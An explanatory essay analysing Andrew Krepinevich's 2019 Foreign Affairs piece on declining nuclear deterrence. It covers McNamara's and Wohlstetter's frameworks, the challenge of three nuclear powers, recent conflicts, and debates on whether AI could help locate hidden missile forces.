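# Andrew Krepinevich's "The Eroding Balance of Terror", AI and nuclear deterrence

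## What is "The Eroding Balance of Terror", and what does it mean by deterrence?

*The Eroding Balance of Terror* is an essay by the American defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich about deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by persuading a rival that attacking would not be worth it. The journal *Foreign Affairs* published it online in December 2018 and in print in its January/February 2019 issue, with the subtitle "The Decline of Deterrence". Krepinevich argues that American leaders have come to take deterrence for granted just as it is getting harder to achieve. He considers its decline the greatest strategic challenge of the era, ahead of the return of great-power rivalry and the spread of advanced weapons. He attributes the decline to new nuclear powers, new kinds of weapon, and human psychology.

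Krepinevich mentions artificial intelligence only twice in the essay, once in a list of untested technologies that make military strength harder to judge and once as a possible aid in identifying attackers. He does not argue there that AI could find the hidden missiles and submarines that nuclear retaliation depends on, a possibility other writers have debated at length.

Krepinevich made the same case more fully in *The Decline of Deterrence*, a report for the Hudson Institute, the Washington think tank where he was a fellow. Unlike the essay, the report covers the danger from small groups that answer to no state, can cause destruction on a large scale, and have little territory or industry to threaten in return. Krepinevich is also more cautious in the report about the essay's claim that deterrence has helped keep the peace among major powers for over seven decades. He grants that nobody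 can prove this and says only that the circumstantial evidence is strong.

After graduating from West Point in 1972, Krepinevich spent 21 years in the US Army, took a doctorate at Harvard, and served in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Net assessment compares rivals' military strengths and considers how each side sees the balance. For that office he wrote "The Military-Technical Revolution: A Preliminary Assessment" in 1992, an influential early paper on how new technology might transform warfare. He later ran another think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, for many years. His training shows in the essay, where much of the argument depends on how Chinese and Russian leaders calculate the balance, as well as on the weapons they own.

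### Denial, punishment and the second strike

Krepinevich divides deterrence into the usual two kinds. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail, while deterrence by punishment does so by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it.

Suppose a leader puts the chance of a successful attack at *p*, the value of success at *G* and the expected losses at *C*. If the leader weighs gains against losses, an attack makes sense only when *pG* − *C* is better than the result of holding back. Denial lowers *p*, while punishment raises *C*. These are the attacker's own estimates, so a strong defender can still fail to deter someone who misjudges that strength.

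Both methods apply to conventional and nuclear war, and Krepinevich intends his argument to cover both kinds of war. But nuclear weapons give states a much stronger reason to rely on punishment, because a defence that stops most of the warheads may still fail to save the cities. Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, told President Lyndon Johnson in a 1964 memorandum, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, that near-perfect protection of the American population was virtually impossible, even if the United States struck first.

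A threat of punishment is vulnerable because the attacker can target the weapons needed to carry it out. Strategists call attacks on an enemy's weapons and command systems counterforce, to distinguish them from attacks on cities and industry. A first strike is an opening nuclear attack, usually meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces. A country that can absorb a first strike and still retaliate with devastating force has a second-strike capability. If that capability is large enough to destroy the attacker as a functioning society, the country has an assured destruction capability. When both sides have one, the condition is called mutual assured destruction.

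Besides assured destruction, McNamara wanted some ability to limit damage to the United States if war came anyway, partly by hitting Soviet missiles and bombers before they took off. Moscow would want the same ability, and he saw that each side's protection would be a problem for the other. As he told Johnson, "our damage limiting problem is their assured destruction problem", and the reverse was also true. An American missile aimed at a Soviet silo might save American lives in a war, but in peacetime it gave Soviet planners a reason to doubt that their own forces would survive.

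That doubt matters most in a crisis. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even under great stress. If two countries keep all their missiles in the open, whoever fires first destroys the other's force and escapes retaliation. Each therefore has a reason to fire, and knowing that the other does too gives it another. If the same missiles are kept where no attack can reach them, neither side loses much by waiting.

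### How much of a force must survive?

McNamara quantified "devastating", which is too vague a standard for deciding how many missiles to buy. He judged that killing some 55 million people and destroying more than two-thirds of industrial capacity would end the Soviet Union as a national society. His staff then estimated what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do if they landed on Soviet cities. The table gives their figures for a country of 240 million people with little protection from fallout. The last column compares each number of warheads with 1,550, the number of deployed strategic weapons that Krepinevich gives for the United States and for Russia under their arms-control agreements.

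| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Soviet industry destroyed | Share of a 1,550-weapon force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 50% | 6% |
| 200 | 46 | 65% | 13% |
| 400 | 68 | 74% | 26% |
| 800 | 94 | 77% | 52% |
| 1,600 | 118 | 80% | more than the whole force |

Four hundred warheads became the benchmark because adding more causes little extra destruction. Doubling the number to 800 raises the share of industry destroyed by only three percentage points, since the extra warheads fall on smaller and smaller towns.

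By this standard, about 26 percent of a 1,550-weapon force must reach its targets. This is stricter than requiring 26 percent to survive, because McNamara's 400 were warheads delivered. He listed four rates that determine how many weapons are delivered: the share of the force on alert, the share of those weapons that survive the enemy's attack, the share that work as designed, and the share that penetrate the enemy's defences. The rates multiply. If alert, reliability and penetration are each 90 percent, then 35 percent of the alert weapons must survive the first strike, so an attacker would have to destroy about two-thirds of them to push retaliation below McNamara's line. If each is 80 percent, half must survive, so the attacker would have to destroy only half.

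McNamara thought the United States far exceeded the threshold. He projected that in the early 1970s its missiles alone would still kill 105 million people after a Soviet attack. In a later public speech, *Mutual Deterrence*, he said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, so 400 was less than a fifth of them. Arsenals are now smaller, so a larger fraction of the weapons has to reach their targets.

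The benchmark is a planner's rule. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, later gave the standard as 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of industry. They call it a judgment by the Secretary of Defense, in a passage quoted in the State Department's documentary history. Most American warheads today have yields well below a megaton, so 400 of them would destroy less than McNamara's 400 would have. Nobody knows how many lost cities would deter a given leader, and far fewer than 400 warheads might be enough. The figure is useful because it turns a question about terror into one about survival rates, which new technology can change.

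### Wohlstetter's six hurdles

Krepinevich's title adapts *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1958 paper by Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Foreign Affairs published a version in January 1959. Wohlstetter argued that deterrence "is not automatic". He was disputing a belief he found almost everywhere among Western politicians and commentators, that once both sides had nuclear weapons, war between them had become suicidal and therefore next to impossible.

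Wohlstetter thought the error was to count the weapons a country has before an attack, when the weapons left after it are the ones that deter. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, had supposed that Soviet aggression would still be madness even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and the United States had only ten bombers with ten hydrogen bombs. Wohlstetter pointed out that this assumes the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers were dispersed to ten sites, each in a strong shelter, he put the chance of any one of them surviving so large an attack at around one in a million.

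A force that is to strike back has to clear six hurdles in succession, and Wohlstetter went through the candidate weapons at each.

1. **Operating in peacetime.** The force must run for years at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms. Keeping more armed bombers in the air makes them harder to catch on the ground, but it also makes an accident more likely.
2. **Surviving the attack.** A bomber squadron that cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years could fall to one missile costing perhaps 16 million. Even after he allowed for missiles that fail or miss, the exchange favoured the attacker by about ten to one. Spreading bombers over more bases was therefore a losing race if it was the only protection.
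3. **Deciding to retaliate and passing on the order.** This is the problem of command and control, the people, sensors and communications through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. Jamming could cut off distant submarines and aircraft, and an attack could destroy the communication centres themselves.
4. **Reaching enemy territory with enough fuel.** Most American bombers of the day needed tankers or overseas bases, and the bases lay close to Soviet missiles.
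5. **Getting past active defences,** meaning fighters and anti-aircraft or anti-missile weapons.
6. **Destroying the target despite shelters and evacuation.** Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people of an unprotected city of 900,000. With good blast shelters the same result would take about 60, and with deep rock shelters possibly more than a thousand.

"A system must get over all six," he wrote, but a design that helps at one hurdle often hurts at another. Because it was mobile and hidden, the Polaris submarine was the best candidate for surviving an attack, but it was among the worst for receiving orders. Its missiles had to be small to go to sea, so they carried fewer decoys to confuse defences and a lighter warhead for sheltered targets. Money spent on one hurdle also leaves fewer weapons to face the rest. The losses compound, as McNamara's rates do, so a force with an 80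 percent chance at each of the five wartime hurdles delivers about a third of its weapons.

The attacker can study all six, pick the weakest, and choose when to attack. Wohlstetter complained that Western writers ignored this advantage by imagining cooperative enemies, who would send bombers over the Arctic through the American radar line and give plenty of warning. He also rejected the comforting idea that uncertainty itself deters. What mattered was how uncertain Soviet planners were, and they had a much better idea of how accurate their missiles were than American planners might have.

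Wohlstetter had another reason for thinking the balance delicate. Deterrence, he wrote, "is a matter of comparative risks". A leader compares the risks of a nuclear attack with those of the alternatives, which might be defeat in a regional war, revolt among allies, or an enemy attack that seems about to come. In the notation above, the value of holding back can fall so low that even a terrible gamble looks better, so a threat that deters in ordinary times may fail in a crisis. Wohlstetter noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. If Soviet leaders expected a surprise attack to keep losses well below that, and waiting looked disastrous, striking first could be the sensible choice.

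### What the essay takes from him

Krepinevich mentions Wohlstetter in a single sentence, crediting him with the observation that Cold War deterrence rested on a "balance of terror", or "mutual assured destruction". This is historically imprecise. McNamara's Pentagon popularized the term "assured destruction" in the 1960s. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a critic, added "mutual" in 1969 so that the initials would spell MAD.

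The sentence also gets Wohlstetter's argument nearly backwards. He used "balance of terror" for a theory he thought complacent, and wrote his article to show how easily the balance could fail. His worry was still common in government in the 1970s. A contributor to the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* on Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed*, a history of American nuclear policy in that decade, notes that most American decision-makers of the period doubted whether their forces would survive an attack. Their doubts make it harder to describe the balance as once secure and now eroding.

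The essay's general attitude, though, is close to Wohlstetter's. Krepinevich's complaint that officials treat deterrence as an article of faith could have come from the 1958 paper, and in the Hudson Institute report he writes that there is nothing "automatic" about deterrence, a word Wohlstetter used.

Krepinevich and Wohlstetter disagree about parity, a rough equality in the size of rival nuclear forces. Krepinevich writes that the superpowers sought parity to keep the balance, and he worries that three great powers cannot all have it. Wohlstetter thought matching the enemy's weapons was the wrong aim, because one obsolete bomber with one outdated bomb might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. A balance between equal forces is dangerous if both are easy to hit, and a well-hidden force can deter a larger one. On this view, losing parity weakens deterrence only if the rivals'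 extra weapons let them destroy more of the force that would strike back.

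## Why did Krepinevich think deterrence was weakening?

Krepinevich first points out that for much of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had over 20,000 warheads, while Britain, China and France had a few hundred at most. Each superpower could therefore plan against the other and largely ignore everyone else. Arms-control agreements then brought the two down to 1,550 deployed strategic weapons each, as China's arsenal was growing. Krepinevich concludes in the Foreign Affairs essay that with three nuclear great powers, none can keep parity with the other two combined.

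### Three-power arithmetic

This is correct as algebra. If the arsenals are *A*, *B* and *C*, the first country matches its two rivals combined when *A* = *B* + *C*, and the second does when *B* = *A* + *C*. Both equations hold only if *C* is zero, so two of the countries can't both match their rivals unless the third has no weapons.

Krepinevich added figures in a second essay, *The New Nuclear Age*, which Foreign Affairs published in April 2022. If all three countries deployed 1,550 weapons, American planners would face 3,100 Russian and Chinese weapons and might want to double their own force. Russia would then face 4,650 American and Chinese weapons. If it built that many, the United States would need 6,200 to catch up. China would hardly want to give up the equal status it had just won, so the race would have no end point.

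Krepinevich applies the same reasoning to assured destruction, using McNamara's benchmark of 400 weapons. If 400 American weapons survived a Chinese attack and the United States fired them at China, it would have nothing left to deter Russia. It would therefore need 800 surviving weapons, which he says would "arguably" require an original arsenal twice as large.

That last step assumes that the share of weapons surviving an attack stays the same. A country can get to 800 by building twice as many equally vulnerable weapons, or by making the ones it has harder to hit. Krepinevich partly concedes this, writing that submarines on patrol are very hard to find and might carry the whole assured destruction force, although they become easy targets when they return to port. He also grants that the three countries' needs would differ. Russia has the smallest population but would have to threaten two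 much larger societies, so it would need the biggest force, which neither rival is likely to accept.

Krepinevich thinks fear could push a country with two nuclear rivals to strike first, even though firing much of its arsenal at one would leave it less to deter the other. He describes this fear with a phrase from the game theorist Thomas Schelling, "the fear of being a poor second for not going first". A government that expects an attack within hours compares striking with being struck, and if it waits, it may face the third power while badly weakened. But a country whose force would mostly survive an attack can still wait, however many rivals it has.

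### Does deterrence need parity?

American analysts disagree about whether the United States needs more nuclear weapons, largely because they disagree about what the weapons are for. Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023), in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*, think the existing force is enough. Greg Weaver argues in Weaver and Woolf's *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control in a Two-Nuclear-Peer Environment* (2024) that the United States may need more than 1,550 deployed warheads, and Lowther and Cimbala, in *Nuclear Strategic Parity in a Tripolar World*, favour a "dynamic" parity with both rivals. According to a 2026 analysis from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, advocates of a larger arsenal want to be able to destroy the more than 300 new missile silos China has built, partly to limit damage to the United States in a war.

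On that view, the United States needs more warheads whenever an adversary builds a new silo. If American weapons exist only to retaliate against the attacker's society, the United States needs more only if the missile in the new silo could destroy American weapons that would otherwise have survived.

China did without nuclear parity for decades. According to Zhang's *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026), Chinese leaders judged their force sufficient in the 1980s, once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and stopped building. Zhang attributes the present expansion mainly to their fear that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could leave China with too little to retaliate, whereas many in Washington see it as a bid for parity. If Zhang is right, there is still a danger of an arms race, but Krepinevich is wrong about its cause. American plans to destroy Chinese missiles lead China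 to build more of them, which gives American planners more targets, and this could happen even if nobody cared about parity.

The better case for parity is political. Krepinevich points out in the 2022 essay that Washington did not want the allies it protected to think it was weaker than Moscow. Allies may well judge strength by the total number of warheads, even where a planner would count only those likely to survive a first strike.

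### How large is China's arsenal?

Krepinevich's 2018 estimate of roughly 300 Chinese weapons was reasonable. Zhang gives about 290 for 2019, while the Pentagon's figure for 2020 was only in the low 200s, according to Mount, Kristensen and colleagues in *Understanding the Two Nuclear Peer Debate* (2025). The latest estimate is about 620, from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute gives the same number in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), but Kristensen and Korda also work with that institute, so the match adds little confirmation.

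China's arsenal has therefore doubled, which supports Krepinevich's concern that it was growing. He wrote that China had enough fissile material for several hundred more weapons a year, but it has added fewer than 50 a year on average since 2019. Kristensen and colleagues report that the stocks estimated in 2023, some 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium, might support about 1,000 warheads in total. Zhang thinks fissile material is less of a constraint than people often assume.

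It is also fairer to compare whole stockpiles than to set 620 beside 1,550, because the larger number counts deployed weapons and China is thought to store nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers. By SIPRI's estimates, even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile.

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach 1,000 from 620, China would have to add about 95 a year, double the recent average, but in December 2025 the Pentagon assessed that production had slowed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Past forecasts have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 800 warheads within ten years, which was far too high. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, complains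 that estimates have been too low and quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous estimate.

The United States, Russia and China do not have equal nuclear arsenals, although China could match either rival in intercontinental missiles by about 2030. New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, ending the legal limit of 1,550 deployed warheads on each side. Days later, Russia's foreign minister said Moscow was still observing the treaty's limits for now, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

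### Blurring conventional and nuclear war

Warhead counts also leave out the threat that non-nuclear weapons pose to nuclear forces. Krepinevich traces Russian theorists' fear of this threat to the Gulf War of 1990–91, when the United States combined advanced surveillance with precision weapons. They worried that such strikes might one day wreck Russia's nuclear arsenal. Russia could fire its surviving weapons, but American defences would intercept some of them, and the United States might respond with a full nuclear strike.

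Krepinevich writes that Russia has designed nuclear weapons with very low yields and adopted a doctrine of using them if its arsenal is in danger or it is losing a conventional war. He suspects similar thinking in China, where leaders have hinted that some nuclear weapons, such as those that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, are acceptable in a conventional conflict. Many American leaders, however, still believe nuclear weapons serve only to deter other nuclear weapons, so they might enter a conventional war without realizing how close it was to becoming nuclear.

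The evidence for the Russian doctrine is disputed. In a 2019 blog post, *On The Lack Of Analytical Utility Of The Concept Of Deterrence*, Cheryl Rofer calls it an open question whether Russia plans to "escalate to de-escalate", meaning to use a small nuclear weapon early to frighten an opponent into stopping. The evidence about China has grown since 2018. The Pentagon's 2025 report, as Kristensen and colleagues quote it, describes China as "probably pursuing" weapons with yields below 10 kilotons.

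Krepinevich's logic is also less one-sided than he presents it. If a losing Russia might use a nuclear weapon, fighting Russia is more dangerous, and an American government that knows this has more reason to stay out. Deterrence fails in his scenario because Washington misreads the risk, a mistake governments can correct. The war in Ukraine offers some evidence on both sides. Rose Gottemoeller (2026), in *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, writes that Vladimir Putin seems to have been on the verge of a tactical nuclear strike early in the invasion, when Russian lines in the southeast were collapsing. Krepinevich would have expected a Russian leader to consider a strike then, but advice from Putin's own commanders and pressure from China and India apparently held him back.

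### Cyberattacks and short warning times

A country that can blind its rival's warning and command systems may expect less retaliation if it strikes first. Krepinevich's example is Israel's 2007 air strike on a reactor under construction in Syria. The Israeli aircraft were not stealthy and the target was valuable, yet Syrian air defences never fired. Some people have speculated that a cyberattack blinded them. Krepinevich introduces this as speculation, but two sentences later he writes of what Israel "seems to have done". Ordinary jamming or poorly prepared crews could also explain why the defences didn't fire. And disabling the command of a large nuclear force would be much harder than fooling an air-defence network for one raid, because the attacker could not rehearse and one surviving submarine might be enough to make the attack fail.

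Krepinevich notes that many of today's nuclear rivals are close neighbours, so they would have less warning of a missile attack than America and Russia would. Leaders may respond by keeping forces on constant alert or letting lower-ranking commanders launch them. Both steps help preserve the ability to retaliate, but they also make an accident more likely. In the longer report for the Hudson Institute, Krepinevich adds that deterrence weakens if even one of those commanders is more willing to take risks than the national leader. If each of 20 commanders had one chance in a thousand of launching without good reason in a crisis, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 2 percent.

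The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is the obvious test. According to SIPRI, India hit Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, but both governments took steps to avoid escalation. The two countries fought even though both have nuclear weapons, but the conflict did not become a nuclear war despite short warning times. One brief conflict cannot show how they would behave in a longer one.

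### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

A Ukrainian drone attack in June 2025 was the clearest later test of Krepinevich's concern about conventional strikes. Ukraine's security services hid short-range drones in cargo trucks near Russian air bases, some as far away as the Amur region on the Chinese border, and launched them remotely over Russia's mobile phone network. Gottemoeller cites Ukrainian assessments that the drones destroyed at least ten strategic bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all, including some used for nuclear command and control.

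Russia said in 2024 that an attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. Ukraine attacked them anyway, using cheap drones, and Russia replied with 400 drones and 40 missiles, all conventional. Krepinevich was right that non-nuclear weapons could damage a nuclear force, though he had in mind advanced American ones. But the doctrine he described did not lead to the nuclear use he feared.

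Russia's submarines and land-based missiles could still retaliate after the raid, so it does not show that anyone could disarm Russia. Bombers parked in the open are the easiest part of a nuclear force to hit, as Wohlstetter had warned in 1958. Ukraine was also an unusual target of deterrence. It was already fighting off an invasion, so it had far less to lose than a country at peace, and it was not trying to clear the way for a nuclear attack of its own. Gottemoeller concludes that nuclear threats are failing to stop conventional attacks, but she thinks deterrence still holds between Russia and NATO, which have avoided fighting each other directly throughout the war.

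### Satellites and seabed cables

The other new battlefields Krepinevich describes are space, cyberspace and the ocean floor. American forces depend heavily on satellites. Undersea cables carry almost all data between continents, and seabed pipelines carry over a quarter of the world's oil and gas. Targets in all three domains are easier to attack than to protect, which weakens deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment is weaker too, because attribution is slow and many states could be responsible. If an attacker sees only one chance in four of being identified, the threatened penalty has to be four times as heavy for the expected punishment to be the same as if identification were certain.

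The argument is persuasive about sabotage, but it is weaker as evidence that a major war has become more likely, since a state may cut cables because it does not dare do anything worse. The risk is greater with satellites that warn of missile launches or carry military orders, because a government that lost them in a crisis might think the loss was the start of a nuclear attack.

Krepinevich adds that no war between major powers has tested the true military balance since 1945, and that new technologies such as AI are especially untested, so rivals may disagree about who would win. This uncertainty could encourage a leader who takes risks or restrain a cautious one, so Krepinevich's case depends on what leaders are like.

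### Loss, overconfidence and fairness

Krepinevich had already applied psychology to nuclear strategy in *Rethinking Armageddon*, a scenario study he wrote with Jacob Cohn for CSBA, his former think tank. In the 2019 essay he relies on prospect theory, which holds that people will risk more to keep what they have than to gain something of equal value. He says this ought to help deterrence because a defender will usually care more about its territory than an attacker does.

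The problem is the reference point, the situation from which people measure gains and losses. People soon treat a gain as normal, but after a loss they tend to keep measuring from their old position. If one country seizes an island from another, both may then regard it as their own. Suppose, for illustration, that losses weigh twice as much as gains. A government that sees the island as a gain will accept expected losses of up to half the island's expected value. A government that believes the island was stolen gives double weight to the island as well, so it will accept expected losses of up to the full value.

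Krepinevich applies this to 1941. American leaders saw Japan's conquests in Asia as losses and imposed an economic embargo to punish Japan for them. Japan's leaders already regarded the conquests as theirs and saw the embargo as an attempt to take them away. He expects the same pattern in the South China Sea, where China is fortifying disputed territory while the United States and its allies still judge gains and losses against the situation before it did so.

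The idea is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe a leader's reference point. Krepinevich infers it from the behaviour he wants to explain. Japan's decision also has a simpler explanation. The embargo was weakening the country month by month, so if its leaders were going to fight at all, they had reason to do it soon.

He next argues that political leaders are unusually optimistic and confident of controlling events, and that dictators are even more so because flatterers surround them. His examples are Hitler's early expansion, Stalin's blockade of West Berlin, Mao's entry into the Korean War and Saddam Hussein's two confrontations with the United States. All four men gambled, and a fair test would also count dictators who considered the risks and backed down. Hitler's moves into the Rhineland, Austria and Czechoslovakia succeeded without a major war, so they are weak evidence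 of excessive optimism. Krepinevich is more careful in the Hudson Institute report, where he says even very risk-tolerant tyrants are not necessarily reckless.

Krepinevich's last evidence comes from the ultimatum game. Player A receives a sum, say $100, and must offer Player B at least $1 of it. If B accepts, they divide the money that way, and if B refuses, both get nothing. A Player B who cared only about money would accept $1. American players typically settled near an even split and tended to refuse offers well below it. In some less developed societies in Central Asia and Latin America, A offered much less and B rarely refused. In other tests, involving societies in Central Asia, East Africa and New Guinea, some players turned down offers of more than half the money. Krepinevich gives no average offers or refusal rates, so readers cannot tell how large the differences were.

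A may make a generous offer out of self-interest. If they are splitting $100 and B always accepts $50 but accepts $20 only half the time, A can expect to keep $50 by offering $50 and $40 by offering $20. B's refusals, rather than A's offers, show that people will give up money to reject unfair offers.

It is doubtful how far these results apply to heads of state. The players divide money they did not have to earn and get a single offer they cannot bargain over. Leaders have advisers, can make counter-offers, and are deciding about millions of lives. The results also describe groups of people, and Krepinevich argues that leaders are not typical people. The foreign societies he mentions do not include Russia or China.

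Krepinevich reads the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an ultimatum game. Kennedy offered not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. Krepinevich says the American missiles in Turkey were "a nonissue" given America's large nuclear advantage, and that Khrushchev should have accepted easily. Khrushchev held out because he wanted fair treatment, and Kennedy quietly agreed to remove the missiles from Turkey.

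Fairness may have mattered, but the missiles in Turkey, on the Soviet Union's southern flank, were also a military problem. Krepinevich argues elsewhere in the essay that nearby missiles cut warning time and undermine deterrence. The American advantage may also have mattered less than he supposes. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, maintain that Kennedy concluded at the height of the crisis that nuclear superiority was, in their words, "a fool's gambit". Khrushchev was also able to ask for more, unlike Player B, and he received it.

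Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, argues that the usual behavioural assumptions of game theory, applied consistently, cannot explain why nuclear deterrence held. A leader whose country lies in ruins gains nothing material by retaliating, so a purely self-interested leader might not retaliate, and the threat would be empty. The threat is more believable from someone who would refuse $20 out of anger. Krepinevich counts this willingness to act against one's material interest as a problem for deterrence, but it may be part of what makes deterrence work.

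Krepinevich grants that human nature has not changed, only our knowledge of it. Psychological research can therefore show that deterrence was always less reliable than its supporters thought, but not that it is eroding. To argue that, he has to rely on the new powers and the new weapons.

### Responses to the essay

The essay has drawn few direct responses. Taiwan's defence ministry published a Chinese translation in its journal of translated military writing in May 2019, and the History News Network posted an extract, but neither took a position on the essay.

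Rofer's post, which appeared two months after Krepinevich's essay, is about deterrence in general and never mentions him. She wrote it because the United States was leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and she expected a lot of loose talk about deterrence to follow. But her argument bears on his. She thinks trade, treaties, diplomacy and domestic politics also helped prevent nuclear war, and that strategists distort the subject when they leave those out. If she is right, deterrence could weaken considerably without war becoming likely, and it could also stay strong while the other reasons for peace disappeared.

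## Could AI expose the forces that would strike back?

Krepinevich mentions AI twice in the Foreign Affairs essay. He counts it among several untested technologies that make the military balance harder to judge, which weakens deterrence. But he also suggests that AI and "big data" may eventually help to identify an attacker quickly, which would make punishment a stronger threat.

If AI raised the chance of catching a saboteur from one in four to one in two, half the penalty would deter equally well. But saboteurs could also use AI to plant false evidence, and a government that can't explain how its software identified a culprit may struggle to convince its allies.

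Neither passage is about finding hidden missiles or submarines. Krepinevich came closer to that in the Hudson Institute's *Beyond the Nuclear Balance*, a net assessment he wrote after Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. Its executive summary reports that some experts expect the oceans to become "far less opaque" over the next decade or so, which would make American missile submarines easier to find. Krepinevich attributes the concern to "current technology trends" without naming AI, and he doesn't endorse the forecast. He asks for a separate study of whether submarine hunters are gaining the advantage, or whether it will shift back and forth as it did in the Battle of the Atlantic.

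Krepinevich's 2023 book, *The Origins of Victory*, lists AI among the fields in which China is experimenting, along with anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic missiles and cyberwar, according to Overy's review, *Military Innovation on the Global Stage* (2024). Overy mentions no argument about AI and submarine detection. Other writers make the detailed case that AI could expose hidden nuclear forces.

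### From sensor to strike

An attack on hidden weapons has four steps. Sensors such as satellites, drones and sonar collect data from places where the weapons might be. Software and analysts sort the data and pick out likely targets. The attacker then tracks each target, because it may have moved since it was found. Finally, a weapon has to arrive before the target moves away. AI could help most with the sorting, since intelligence agencies already collect more data than their analysts can examine. It could also speed up tracking by pointing sensors back at a target.

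Speed matters because the area to search grows with the square of the time since the target was last seen. Suppose a missile launcher can drive at 60 kilometres an hour. Thirty minutes after the last sighting, roughly the flight time of a land-based missile between the United States and Russia or China, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the circle is only about 310 square kilometres. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in a March 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast that most unclassified models assume the attacker bombards the whole search area with nuclear warheads. On that assumption, a smaller area takes fewer warheads.

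The attacker has to succeed at every step, so the chances of failure compound, as they do for the retaliating side in Wohlstetter's hurdles. If sensors detect 97 percent of the launchers, software identifies 99 percent of those, and tracking and the final strike each succeed 95 percent of the time, about 13 launchers in every 100 survive.

### A hundred launchers among 100,000 vehicles

Telling missile launchers from other vehicles is harder than a detector's accuracy suggests. Suppose a country has 100,000 large vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers, and a detector recognises 99 percent of the launchers but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles. It would find 99 launchers but also flag 999 other vehicles, so only 9 percent of its alarms would be correct. An attacker who fired one warhead at every flagged vehicle would use 1,098 warheads, about 70 percent of a 1,550-weapon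 force, and would still miss one launcher on average.

Looking again changes the result a great deal. The table assumes that the errors in each look are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the next.

| Rule for calling a vehicle a launcher | Launchers found | False alarms | Correct alarms | Chance of finding all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 99 | 999 | 9% | 37% |
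| Flagged on both of two looks | 98 | 10 | 91% | 13% |
| Flagged on all three looks | 97 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 5% |
| Flagged on any two of three looks | 99.97 | 30 | 77% | 97% |

An attacker that targets only objects flagged on every look avoids nearly all the false alarms but misses more launchers. If it instead targets anything flagged on at least two of three looks, it has a 97 percent chance of finding every launcher but wastes about 30 warheads. So false alarms alone would not protect mobile missiles from an attacker with time for several looks.

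Repeated passes may not expose every launcher, because errors on different passes are not always independent. A hundred more passes will not find five launchers that stay in tunnels, and a good decoy will look like a launcher every time. The defender therefore needs to make the attacker repeat the same mistakes. Using different kinds of sensor helps the attacker, because radar or a lack of radio traffic may reveal a decoy that fools a camera.

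### Mobile missiles

Russia and China both carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks. In the best-known attempt to hunt such vehicles, during the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew roughly 1,500 strikes in 43 days against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers (Loss, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*). Aircrews reported destroying about 80, but the official survey afterwards could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Most of what they hit seems to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that resembled launchers.

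Sensors have improved greatly since then. Loss describes a calculation by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press in which 20 radar satellites cover at least 90 percent of North Korea's roads up to 50 times a day, and eight drones watch about 97 percent of them continuously. Even 50 evenly spaced passes a day would leave gaps of 29 minutes, which the drones would largely fill. Loss objects that Lieber and Press assume the attacker identifies every launcher a sensor sees. North Korea is also much smaller than Russia or China, where drones would have to cross far more defended territory.

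Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, doubted that AI could reliably identify the objects that sensors detect. Photographs of launchers are much scarcer than photographs of trucks, so a program trained for overall accuracy learns to favor the label "truck". In the example above, a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.9 percent of the time. Adding artificial pictures of launchers to the training data helps the program find more launchers, but it also mistakes more trucks for launchers. An opponent can also redesign its launchers or plant misleading data, and nobody can rehearse a disarming strike to see whether the software works. Loss and Johnson concluded that such a strike would remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

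Some of their argument depended on the limits of software in 2019. They wrote that AI struggled to infer what a vehicle is for from its shape and could not learn rich concepts from a few examples, but newer models are much better at both. They also drew a comparison with the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a list of cities, and pointed out that 60 cities allow more routes than there are atoms in the universe. The comparison was weak even then, because by 2006 mathematicians had found the shortest route through 85,900 points without trying every route. Better software doesn't remove their stronger objections, which are that the enemy will interfere and that the attacker can't rehearse.

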